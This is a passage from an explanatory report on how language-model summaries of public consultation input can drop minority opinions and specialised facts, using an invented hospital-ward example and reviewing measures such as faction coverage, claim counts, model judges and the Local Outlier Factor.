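# Minority and specialised voices in language-model summaries of group input, and what iterative deliberation changes

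## What happens when a language model sums up what a group said?

Governments, citizens' assemblies and online platforms ask large numbers of people for written comments and then need to summarise them. Many now use large language models for part of this work. These programs learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which also enables them to sort, condense and rewrite text. The summary may be a paragraph, a list of themes with a count beside each, or a full report. Officials who cannot read every comment read the summary instead, and they will probably never learn what it leaves out.

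Much of the practice is still at the pilot stage, but the pilots are large. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool called Consult, which processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry (Horton, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, 2025). According to the UK government's sign-up page for civil servants, *Consult* (2026), demand exceeded capacity in July 2026 and full rollout was due in 2027. The Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) had processed 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which puts the saving at 50 to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. In Kentucky, Google's incubator Jigsaw turned 3,940 ideas from nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area into a public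 report (Jigsaw, *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*). Canada's industry department ran 64,600 responses through a system that included four language models (ISED, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy*, 2026). According to The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026), the OECD found 50 cases of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries.

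WeVis, a Thai group that gathers public views on constitutional reform, chose not to have AI summarise its discussions. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis made this choice because it believes summarising favours the majority's consensus.

### From comments to report

Summarising a group's input usually takes five steps: collection, filtering, grouping, drafting and human editing. A comment can be lost at any of them, and some are lost before a model starts drafting.

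How input is collected determines what a model can summarise. A government consultation typically asks set questions and leaves a box for free text. Polis, an online platform in use since 2012, asks one open question, lets people post short statements, and has everyone else vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on them. About 90% of Polis participants only vote, so the statements come from a small part of the group.

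In the filtering step, moderators or software remove abuse, duplicates and comments that seem off topic. Deciding what is off topic takes judgement, and the team behind Polis has seen moderators delete reasonable statements that challenged how the organisers had framed the question.

Most of the compression comes from grouping. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, describes the stages of Consult. A model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then takes the responses in batches, sorted by that label, and lists the topics in each batch. Further prompts tell the model to merge similar topics into a much shorter list and reword them in neutral language. In the last step, the model goes back through the responses and attaches topics to each. A response may get several topics or none. The transport ministry's CAT follows a similar process,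 but its models explicitly look for themes that few people raise, which the ministry calls "golden insights", as well as the main themes.

Some systems stop there and give officials a table of themes. Others also draft prose. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* explains that Jigsaw's software uses Google's Gemini model to summarise each subtopic from the statements under it, and then to write an overview from those summaries. A point left out of the subtopic summaries therefore cannot appear in the overview.

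In the CAT procedure, officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes before the models assign themes to any response. This check is useful because the tool misses some themes. In the ministry's comparison, the tool on its own found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had listed separately. In live use the figure was 90%, but the reviewers had seen the tool's list before settling their own, which makes agreement easier.

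*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that civil servants' own analysis of large consultations is plausibly "lossy and biased" too, because people cannot reliably process so much text. Analysts usually build their list of themes from a sample, and the transport ministry's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. In a consultation with 10,000 responses, any one comment has at most a 2% chance of being in that sample, though an analyst may still read it later when sorting the rest. People also disagree about what they read. In DSIT's own test, two policy advisers chose the same themes for a response only 62% of the time, and Consult matched their supervisor's choices just as often.

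### A hundred comments on a hospital ward

An invented case illustrates the losses. A hospital asks the public whether to close one of its wards, and 100 people reply. Seventy favour closure because the ward costs too much. Twenty oppose it. Nine want the hospital to delay the decision. The last reply comes from a pharmacist, who takes no side but reports that the ward has the only cold store for certain medicines and that nobody has planned where they will go. Neither the other 99 people nor the hospital's board knows this.

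A model might produce the following summary:

> Most respondents support closing the ward, mainly because of what it costs to run, although some oppose the plan. Respondents also asked the hospital to manage any change carefully.

The summary reads well and contains no outright false statements. It includes the view of the seventy and their reason, but omits the cold store. The twenty appear only as "some", which a reader could take to mean three. The nine asked the board to wait, which it could have done, but the summary reduces their request to a wish for careful management that nobody would dispute.

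The nine hold a minority opinion, meaning a view that few participants share. The pharmacist's reply is a specialised contribution, meaning a comment based on knowledge or experience that few others have. Adding numbers to the summary would help the nine a good deal, since "9% want a delay" is short and accurate. It would not help the pharmacist, whose report would shrink to "1% mentioned storage", because the importance of a fact does not depend on how many people know it. The board could also have discovered the nine with an opinion poll that offered delay as an option, but nobody could have written a poll question about the cold store without already knowing about it.

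A random check is also less likely to include the pharmacist's reply than at least one of the nine. The transport ministry sizes its human review so that officials can be about 95% confident of having missed no main theme. A hospital official who wanted the same confidence of reading at least one of the nine would need to read 28 of the 100 replies, chosen at random, but would need to read 95 to be as confident of reading the pharmacist's.

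The model may also misinterpret technical knowledge. DSIT lists specialist language, acronyms and legal terms among Consult's risks, and tries to reduce the problem by adding background on the consultation to the model's instructions and by working with experts in the field.

### How a computer measures likeness of meaning

Grouping comments requires a way to tell whether two of them are about the same thing. One approach is to ask a language model directly, as Consult does. Another is to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a comment concerns money, the ward itself and medicines.

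| Comment | Money | Ward | Medicines | Similarity to the first comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the ward, it costs too much" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Shut it and save the money" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "The ward's cold store has nowhere to go" | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.36 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for all three lists here. The first two comments give (4 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (0 × 0) = 24, and 24 divided by 5 × 5 is 0.96. The first and third give 9, so their similarity is 0.36. A value of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

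A program that groups comments by similarity would put the seventy about cost in one tight cluster and leave the pharmacist's reply on its own. It then has to add that reply to the nearest cluster, where it will look untypical, or set it aside as an outlier. Both are reasonable ways to tidy data, but either can lose the pharmacist's comment.

Embeddings can also make opposing comments look similar. "Keep the ward open, it does not cost too much" is about money and the ward, like the first comment, so its embedding may be almost the same. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that a statement and its negation received nearly identical embeddings. The paper mentions this in passing and gives no figures, and newer embedding models may do better, but a high cosine similarity on its own is weak evidence that two people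 agree. The paper suggests combining embeddings with people's votes or with a language model's reading of the text. Consult reduces the risk by sorting responses into agreement and disagreement before it looks for topics.

### What the early Polis experiments hoped for and feared

The same paper is an early and unusually frank account of what language models might do for public discussion. Its authors came from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, and from the AI company Anthropic. Until then, Polis had avoided language technology. It sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes alone and identified the statements that divided or united the groups.

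The weak point of Polis was its automatic final report, which stayed so close to the raw data that a mayor, for example, could not use it until an analyst had spent dozens of hours on it. Small and colleagues hoped that a model could do much of that work. They also hoped to show participants summaries during the conversation and let them respond, which a human analyst could hardly do at scale.

The researchers tried Anthropic's Claude on a 2018 conversation in which 2,000 people discussed what should change in Bowling Green. The model could read only part of the material at once, so they had it summarise batches of comments and then merge the summaries. One summary listed subjects of broad agreement, such as traffic and public amenities, and added: "A few lighthearted or isolated comments did not show clear agreement or disagreement." That description could cover a pharmacist's warning as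 well as a joke. The researchers judged that the summary agreed with their manual analysis. It may well have done so on the main points, but they did not check what the isolated comments contained. A later version of Claude could read the whole conversation in one pass, and its summaries were more detailed and clearer about which group held which position.

The researchers worried that a model might invent details, and automatic checks for invention did not always match human judgement. Biases from training might also affect what the model picked out. When the researchers had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were closer to those of the more progressive of the two opinion groups. Summaries might fail to cover the full range of views. Consensus statements written by a model might push Polis back towards majority rule, whereas the platform looks for agreement across groups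 so that the largest cannot decide alone. The researchers' strongest warning was against replacing participants with simulations of them, which they called "catastrophic" for deliberation at scale.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists summarising thousands of contributions among the ways models can help democracy. In her Reboot Democracy essay *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck, who studies public engagement, replies in effect that compressing public input is never neutral, because each summary determines what an institution will learn. She asks that the people represented be able to contest the result.

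### Summarising once, or going back

Every government system described so far uses direct summarisation, in which a model reads the participants' comments and writes a summary or list of themes, and no draft is shown to the participants or anyone acting for them. Officials may revise the text heavily, but the pharmacist never sees it and cannot point out that the cold store is missing.

Iterative deliberation adds at least one round in which somebody responds to a draft or a position and the text or the positions then change. "Deliberation" here covers three quite different procedures.

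**People criticise drafts.** *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, which uses a model as a mediator. Participants write their opinions, and the model drafts a group statement. The participants then say what is wrong with the draft, and the model revises it.

**Delegate agents rate or write statements.** Each participant gets an AI agent that predicts their judgements from what they have written or answered. Over several rounds, the agents score candidate statements or propose their own, and the procedure keeps and reworks the statements that score best.

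**Agents discuss openly.** Several AI agents each start with an assigned position or piece of information. They read and answer one another's messages over multiple turns, and the outcome comes from their final positions or from a summary of the exchange.

In the hospital case, the first procedure shows the draft to the pharmacist, who knows about the cold store and can object. A delegate agent can object only if its information about the pharmacist includes the cold store. An agent given only "hospital worker, undecided on closure" would probably approve the two-sentence summary. In an open discussion, the agent with this information has to raise it, and the others have to take it seriously while most of the discussion is about cost.

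## What would it mean for a summary to represent everyone, and how can that be measured?

To compare these procedures, researchers need a way to judge which of two texts better represents a group. They usually call this representativeness, but the word covers at least four standards, and a summary can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards, one summary

The oldest standard gives each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. A rival standard requires every distinct viewpoint to appear, however few people hold it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the names many researchers now use for these ideas. A model shows "distributional pluralism" when its answers match the spread of opinion in a population, and "Overton pluralism" when it sets out the whole range of reasonable views. The second term refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that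 people treat as acceptable in public debate.

Recognition is a more personal standard, met when each participant finds their own view in the text. The remaining standard is that the summary keeps every fact that could change the decision. Each standard leads to a different judgement of the invented hospital summary, which reported majority support for closing the ward, "some" opposition and a wish for careful management.

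| Standard | How the hospital summary does |
|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | Well for the two large camps, which have 78% and 22% of their combined members and get 74% and 26% of the words that state a position |
| Every distinct viewpoint | Half: closure and opposition appear, delay and the cold store do not |
| Each person's recognition of their own view | Well on average: 4.29 out of 5 |
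| Every decision-relevant fact | Fails: the cost appears, the cold store does not |

Of the summary's 29 words, 14 give the case for closure, 5 mention the opposition, and 10 are a call for careful management, which is not any particular group's position. The ratings behind the 4.29 average are also invented. The seventy give the summary 5 because it includes their position and their reason. The twenty give it 3 because it mentions them without giving their reason. The nine who wanted a delay give it 2, and the pharmacist gives it 1.

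A board that saw only the average rating would think the summary a success. If an editor added the cold store and the pharmacist's rating rose from 1 to 5, the average would rise by 0.04. Giving each view space in strict proportion to its support would not help either, since one reply in a hundred would get less than a third of a word in a text of this length. Giving every viewpoint a place does help the pharmacist, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns of false balance when nobody has properly defined the range of views. If each of the four views got an equal sentence, a reader would not guess that one of them had seventy supporters.

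The right standard depends on what the board wants the text for. Proportion suits a board that uses the consultation as a rough vote. A board that wants to know which objections it will face needs every viewpoint, and one that hopes participants will accept the text as theirs needs them to recognise their views in it. To plan the closure, the board needs to know about the cold store. A long report could satisfy all four standards by listing every view and fact with the number of people who raised it, but in a short one, meeting one standard leaves less room for the others.

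### Measuring shares of the text

Measures of proportion come from research on summarising product reviews and political tweets, and most of them date from before 2025. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026), researchers first asked whether a summary reflected the social groups whose texts it condensed, and later whether it also covered the range of opinions. They also described "opinion smoothing", in which a system merges varied opinions into one overall sentiment.

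*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) used four of these older measures, three from other researchers in 2023 and one from the team's own work in 2024. All four compare the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the source texts. If a model summarises six positive and two negative reviews, and nine of the ten opinions in its summary are positive, the negative share falls from 25% to 10%, a shortfall of 15 percentage points. The "unfair error rate" measures the size of such shortfalls, and the "binary unfair rate" measures how often summaries have one. "Second-order fairness" measures how unevenly the unfairness falls on the different sides. Second-order SPD uses a program to label each sentence of the summary by side, then compares the resulting shares with those in the source.

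When simply asked for a summary, five models had binary unfair rates between 55% and 58%. These models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, so the figures are out of date.

These measures only work if the sides are defined in advance, and the tests used two. With the labels "for" and "against", the hospital summary would look nearly perfect, because neither the nine nor the pharmacist would have a label. Vague sentences can also inflate a group's apparent share of the summary. If a program credited the ten words about careful management to the nine, the nine would appear to have 34% of the text, almost four times their share, even though the summary leaves out their request for a delay.

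Researchers have also studied proportional representation in lists of statements. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that in a list of seven, two very popular statements may be enough to satisfy one common guarantee of proportionality, so the other five could be any statements at all.

### Rating one opinion against one summary

The most direct way to measure recognition is to ask people how well a summary reflects their opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models then produced 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Six new people judged each summary. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how far the summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and how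 neutral the summary was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it. They then compared it with another summary on the same four points.

The raters had not written the opinions being summarised. A low rating may therefore mean that a model left out a view, or that nobody in the sample had expressed it. The design is reasonable for testing whether a summary represents the wider public, but it cannot show whether a particular contributor's comment was included.

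Human ratings cost money, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that reads one person's opinion and one summary and then rates the summary. The same researchers tested this by giving several general-purpose models the same items people had rated. For representativeness, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's was around 0.30 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It stayed below 0.4 for every quality rated. DeliberationJudge, a small model the team trained on the human ratings, reached about 0.48 overall. Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings themselves. Only one person rated each item, so nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

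A summary can most easily earn high ratings by saying things that nobody would dispute. Most of the hundred respondents could find something of their own view in "manage any change carefully", and a rating scale gives them no way to report that the sentence is uninformative to the board. Averaging the ratings then hides anyone whom the summary represents poorly, as it hid the pharmacist.

One remedy is to report the minority's average separately, but the result depends on who counts as the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* identified minorities in two ways: by asking people whether their opinion differed from most people's, and by using embeddings to find comments with unusual content. The two groups overlapped by less than 10% on both questions it examined. One person who felt in the minority on tariffs had written only that more data was needed, which was a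 common view. Another person wrote an unusual comment, that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority. The pharmacist, too, might not think of a fact about a cold store as a minority opinion.

### Choosing between two texts

People and models often find it easier to compare two texts than to rate one alone. A text's pairwise win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) computed this rate in *Habermolt* for a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. A model judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between a candidate statement and a baseline that a single model call had written from all the opinions. Because judges may favour whichever text comes first, they ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same.

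Dropping the inconsistent verdicts makes the result look more decisive. If 40 of 100 agents favour the candidate in both orders, 20 favour the baseline in both, and 40 switch, the win rate is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, even though only 40% of the agents consistently favour the candidate.

The choice of judge can also reverse the result. One method Low and colleagues tested was a single model call with an instruction to be specific. Its statements had a win rate of 0.26 when GPT-5.4 mini judged them and 0.87 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The agents, opinions and statements were the same, but one judge ranked the method far below the baseline and the other ranked it far above. A win rate from a single model judge is therefore weak evidence unless people's own choices support it.

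Shared style may contribute to the problem. The researchers first used a GPT judge to compare texts written by GPT and Gemini models, and the win rates varied considerably depending on which model had written which text. They then had one Gemini model write all the new statements and used judges from other companies. This removes the most obvious bias, although two judges may still score the same kind of prose higher.

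A win rate also works like a majority vote. Suppose an editor deletes "although some oppose the plan" from the hospital summary and uses the space for more detail on costs. If the seventy prefer the new version and the other thirty prefer the old one, the new version has a win rate of 0.70, even though it no longer mentions the opposition. Low and colleagues noticed that trying to satisfy all the agents at once also favours generic language, because a statement can then hardly go beyond their common ground. They therefore scored separately how far a policymaker could act on each statement.

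### Counting the factions that feel represented

Faction coverage stops a large group from outvoting a small one by counting groups instead of people. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* as part of a test called OvertonBench. They gave 1,208 people in the United States three questions each from a set of 60. For each question, participants wrote a short answer, then read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers by other participants.

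A program adapted from Polis sorted people with similar votes into factions. A faction counts as covered if its members' mean rating reaches a threshold, which OvertonBench sets at 4. With K factions in all, coverage is

C = (1/K) × (number of factions whose mean rating reaches the threshold).

OvertonBench scores a model's own answer to a question, which the model writes without seeing anyone's comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applied the formula to statements made on behalf of a group. AI agents standing in for Swiss lawmakers gave the ratings, and the threshold was 3.75. One illustration has four factions of 5, 4, 2 and 2 members and a statement that covers only the two largest. The ratings below are invented to fit this illustration.

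| Faction | Members | Mean rating | Covered at 3.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.3 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 3.1 | No |
| D | 2 | 2.6 | No |

Two of the four factions reach the threshold, so coverage is (1/4) × 2 = 0.5, although 9 of the 13 people (69%) belong to a covered faction. A statement that covered only factions C and D would also score 0.5, although those factions contain only 4 of the 13 people.

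Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each faction by its size, which would give 0.69 here. In their own example, on gun control, a model's answer covered two of six viewpoints, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%. The unweighted score was 0.33 and the weighted score 0.66. The unweighted version follows the standard of including every viewpoint, while the weighted one moves back towards proportional representation. Researchers who report only one score are therefore choosing a standard, even if they don't state it.

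The eight models averaged 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. Even if each faction could pick whichever of the eight answers suited it best, coverage would reach only 0.69. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

The votes seem to pick out real differences of opinion. People approved of 85% of the answers they judged from their own faction and 49% of those from other factions. But the number of factions depends on the program's settings, and the same statement can get a different coverage score when that number changes. If the program merged C and D, their joint mean would be 2.85 and coverage would rise to 2 out of 3, or 0.67. If it put all thirteen people into one faction, their mean of 3.76 would just pass the threshold, and coverage would be 1.

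Very small factions cause the opposite problem. On one OvertonBench question, about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered four of eight factions and scored 0.5. Those four factions contained only 6.8% of the participants. About 60 people answered each question, so each of the four factions was probably one person, and half of the possible score depended on those four people's ratings. On another question, the same model covered only 2 of 13 factions, but those two contained 82% of the participants.

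The threshold also affects scores and rankings. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it to between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but typically about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. Lowering the threshold can raise scores but never reduce them, so Gudiño-Rosero's results at 3.75 are not directly comparable with OvertonBench's at 4.

Length can inflate coverage, because a longer text has room for more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training models to be helpful shifts them towards longer responses, each combining content that would otherwise have been spread over several. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a system can look more pluralistic simply by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. Gudiño-Rosero limited the generated statements to 200 tokens (words or parts of words).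 Comparisons between texts of different lengths need a safeguard against this inflation, and a length limit is the simplest.

Generic wording helps less here than with an average, because the text has to satisfy each faction separately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) between people's ratings of a model's political neutrality and the number of factions it covered. They suggest that a centrist or generic answer may seem neutral because it leaves out minority views. The comparison included only seven models, so the result is only suggestive.

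A text can also cover every faction and still mislead its readers. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement may blend minority concerns into a single collective voice, so that each faction recognises its view but an outsider cannot see that the factions disagree. The hospital's pharmacist could be left out even if every faction is covered, because factions come from votes on other people's statements. Someone who takes no side on closure might vote much like several other respondents. The program would put them in the same faction, and the text could cover that faction without mentioning the cold store.

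Replacing human raters with a model judge raises further doubts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each rating from the person's written answer and examples of how that person had rated other responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other ratings was off by 0.70, so most of the judge's accuracy probably came from knowing how generously each person rated. They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between model scores based on human ratings and those based on predictions. However, they replaced the ratings of only one model at a time and kept the human scores for the other seven, which makes close agreement easier. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people's ratings gave a score of 0.226 and the judge's gave 0.329, enough to move it from seventh place to second.

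### Counting the claims that survive

Claim counts come closest to the standard of keeping every relevant fact. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a method built on Reddit discussions. A model splits the comments into claims that each make a single point, and a program groups the claims that mean the same thing. A model then checks which groups appear in a response. The score is the share of groups that appear, so PluralEval needs no ratings from the people who wrote the comments.

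In the hospital case, the replies contain at least six claims: the ward should close, it costs too much, it should stay open, the decision should wait, the ward has the only cold store for certain medicines, and nobody has planned where those medicines will go. The summary keeps the first three and scores 0.5.

The result depends on how finely the program divides the material. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by people with reviews written by models. The best model covered 98% of the individual aspects of a book that the human reviews mentioned. Every model's coverage was considerably lower when measured by whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of aspects that people put together in a review. Similarly, a summary that said "some respondents mentioned medicines" would be credited with covering the topic even though it left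 out the warning.

The models that do the counting also make mistakes. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from structured debates and Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. The hospital summary contains such a concession, "although some oppose the plan". Reviewers of PluralEval asked for evidence that its matching of claims was reliable and that higher scores correlated with people's own sense of pluralism. The authors replied that they had checked the matching against human judgement and that their findings held. One reviewer also objected that the method mostly treats a view from a few comments like a far more popular one. This helps specialised contributions, because the pharmacist's facts count as much as the claim about costs.

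Some studies compare embeddings of the comments and the summary instead of comparing claims. They use measures such as a semantic coverage score or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. A summary can score well on such measures because it shares the comments' topic or style, even if it doesn't share their content. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) argues for comparing model texts with individual human responses, because fixed categories can miss details such as the events and relationships that a person describes. People often convey specialised knowledge through such details, by describing what happened in one place.

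These counts give every claim the same weight. Restoring only the request for a delay would raise the hospital summary's score from 3 to 4 claims out of 6, and so would restoring only the fact that the ward has a cold store. A version that omitted only the last claim would score 5 out of 6, but the board would still not know that the medicines had nowhere to go. To weight the claims properly, someone would have to mark which ones are relevant to the decision, and in this case only the pharmacist knew enough to do it.

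## Do language models represent minority opinions less well than common ones?

Language models probably do represent minority opinions less well than common ones, but the measured difference is small and may be partly due to how researchers measured it. The most direct evidence comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, in which 4,500 people rated summaries against their own opinions. The team used those ratings to train a model judge, scored 18 language models with it, and compared the scores for minority opinions with the rest. Despite the title, participants wrote their opinions separately, without deliberating or seeing a draft they could correct, so all the results concern direct summarisation.

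### Ten questions and one plain instruction

The project's dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions. Five are two-sided and ask whether the Trump administration's tariffs will do good or harm, whether the government should provide basic health insurance, whether it should enforce vaccination and quarantine in severe epidemics, whether it should accept more refugees, and whether social media users should have to register under their real names. The other five are open-ended and concern tipping, AI's effect on the respondent's life, cuts to academic funding, influencers as a profession, and the rapid replacement of phones and other devices. For each question, 300 people gave answers, and each person answered only one question.

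The summarising models were given a short instruction to write "an overall summary of the comments" without mentioning the number of participants, though they could use percentages. They were not asked to include minority views or unusual points. A more careful instruction might produce better summaries, so the results describe what models do by default.

### Training a model to predict people's ratings

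The team wanted to score every summary against every opinion behind it. With 18 models, ten questions, three attempts at each summary and samples of 10 to 300 opinions, there were about 700,000 pairs to score. Most general-purpose models took more than eight seconds per pair, so scoring them one at a time would take about 65 days. DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per pair, or about six hours in all.

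DeliberationJudge builds on DeBERTa, a small language model that analyses text instead of writing it. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, then predicts how that person would score the summary on the four qualities that people had rated. The team trained it on the answers of 3,600 raters and kept the other 900 for testing. To train on both the ratings from 1 to 5 and the comparisons between summaries, the team spread the comparisons over a wider scale, from −1 to 7, and converted everything to a scale from 0 to 1:

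score = (rating + 1) / 8

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, so a difference of 0.08 between two of the judge's scores equals 0.64 points on the scale people used.

The team trained with a Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of the error up to a threshold and more slowly above it. They set the threshold at 1, the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 1, so in practice the training minimised squared errors. Models trained this way tend to predict values close to the average when the correct answer is uncertain.

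On the 900 test answers, DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings. The next-best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20, but it had only the human raters' guidelines. The gap was smaller when the team also showed GPT-5 five rated examples. On representativeness, the rank correlation with people's ratings, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size, was 0.37 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

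The test was also easier than it looks, because nearly every summary in it had already appeared in training with other people's ratings. Six people rated each summary, and the team split their ratings at random between training and test. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, DeliberationJudge's rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on the same ratings also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16 for representativeness.

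A judge that often misjudges individuals could still rank models correctly. The team could check this for only the five models whose summaries people had rated, and the judge's ranking on representativeness had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's. A judge would get that figure if it swapped the first and third models and placed the other three correctly. Random guessing would match people's ranking at least this well 17.5% of the time (21 of the 120 possible orders). Other model judges are no safer for ranking, since Low and colleagues saw one method's result reverse when they changed judges.

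### Eighteen models and a plateau at about 100 opinions

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Their overall scores, which average the four qualities, are close together. The last column below shows the scores converted back to the scale that people used.

| Model | Judge's overall score | Equivalent rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (highest) | 0.622 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 | 3.91 |
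| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.583 | 3.66 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.571 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (lowest) | 0.550 | 3.40 |

The best model, GPT-5 Mini, scored only 0.58 rating points higher than the worst, Qwen3-0.6B, which is a tiny model. Summarising short opinions may be easy enough for almost any model, or DeliberationJudge may miss much of what separates a good summary from a mediocre one. Eleven of the 18 models did better on the two-sided questions than on the open ones. Scores were above average on tipping, where opinions were concentrated, and lower on influencers, where people raised many different points.

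The team also varied the number of opinions a model read, from 10 to all 300. Average scores rose until the sample reached about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to use larger sets. But even a perfect summariser's scores might level off, because a random sample of 100 already contains most of the common views and the other 200 opinions mostly repeat them.

The rise before the plateau is harder to explain, because it should be easier for a model to represent ten people fairly than a hundred. One possible explanation is that summaries of larger samples are longer and more detailed. The researchers suspect that length or position influenced people's comparisons of summaries, and DeliberationJudge was trained on those comparisons.

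As with the hospital summary, an average shows little about how well rare views are represented. If a summary of 300 opinions left out three people completely and their ratings for representativeness fell from 5 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.005 on the judge's scale, about the margin of error the researchers give for a model's overall score. The team therefore had to score people with rare views separately to find out how well the summaries represented them.

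### People who felt they were in the minority

For this part of the study, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on the tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each person whether they thought most Americans would see the matter differently. People who answered yes counted as the minority, and those who answered no or were unsure formed the comparison group. Models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge scored how well each summary represented each person.

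The self-described minority scored lower with every model. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 for some models, or 0.64 points on the five-point scale. That is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. On AI, the gap was about 0.02, or 0.16 points.

The researchers think the tariff gap is larger because fewer people felt they were in the minority on that question, which made their views easier to overlook. The wording of the questions may also matter. People can take sides on tariffs, so a respondent can have a fair idea of what the majority thinks. When people are asked how AI has changed their lives, they describe an experience, and it is less clear what it would mean to differ from most people.

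### Finding unusual comments with the Local Outlier Factor

Since people may be wrong about what others think, the team also looked for minority opinions in the text itself. They turned each opinion into an embedding of 384 numbers and used the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a standard method for finding points in sparser areas than their neighbours.

LOF first finds each comment's k nearest neighbours, where k is a number the researcher chooses. It then measures how crowded the area around the comment is:

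density = 1 / (average adjusted distance to the k nearest neighbours)

The adjusted distance to a neighbour is either the real distance or the neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This keeps near-duplicates from producing enormous densities. The final step compares the comment with its neighbours:

LOF = (average density of the neighbours) / (the comment's own density)

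A value near 1 means the comment's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. In the invented example below, four comments from the hospital consultation lie on a line instead of in 384 dimensions, and k is 2.

| Comment | Position | Average adjusted distance | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | 0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Costs too much | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
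| A waste of money | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| The cold store has nowhere to go | 6 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 2.6 |

The cold store comment's nearest neighbours are 4 and 5 units away, so its average distance is 4.5 and its density is 1/4.5, or 0.22. Its neighbours' densities are 0.67 and 0.50, which average 0.58. Dividing 0.58 by 0.22 gives about 2.6.

The team set k at 20 and ran LOF separately within groups of similar comments, rather than on all 1,000 together. They grouped the tariff comments by whether people expected good effects, bad effects or neither, and used a program to sort the AI comments into eight topics. They counted the 10% of comments with the highest LOF values in each group as the minority, which came to 108 people on tariffs.

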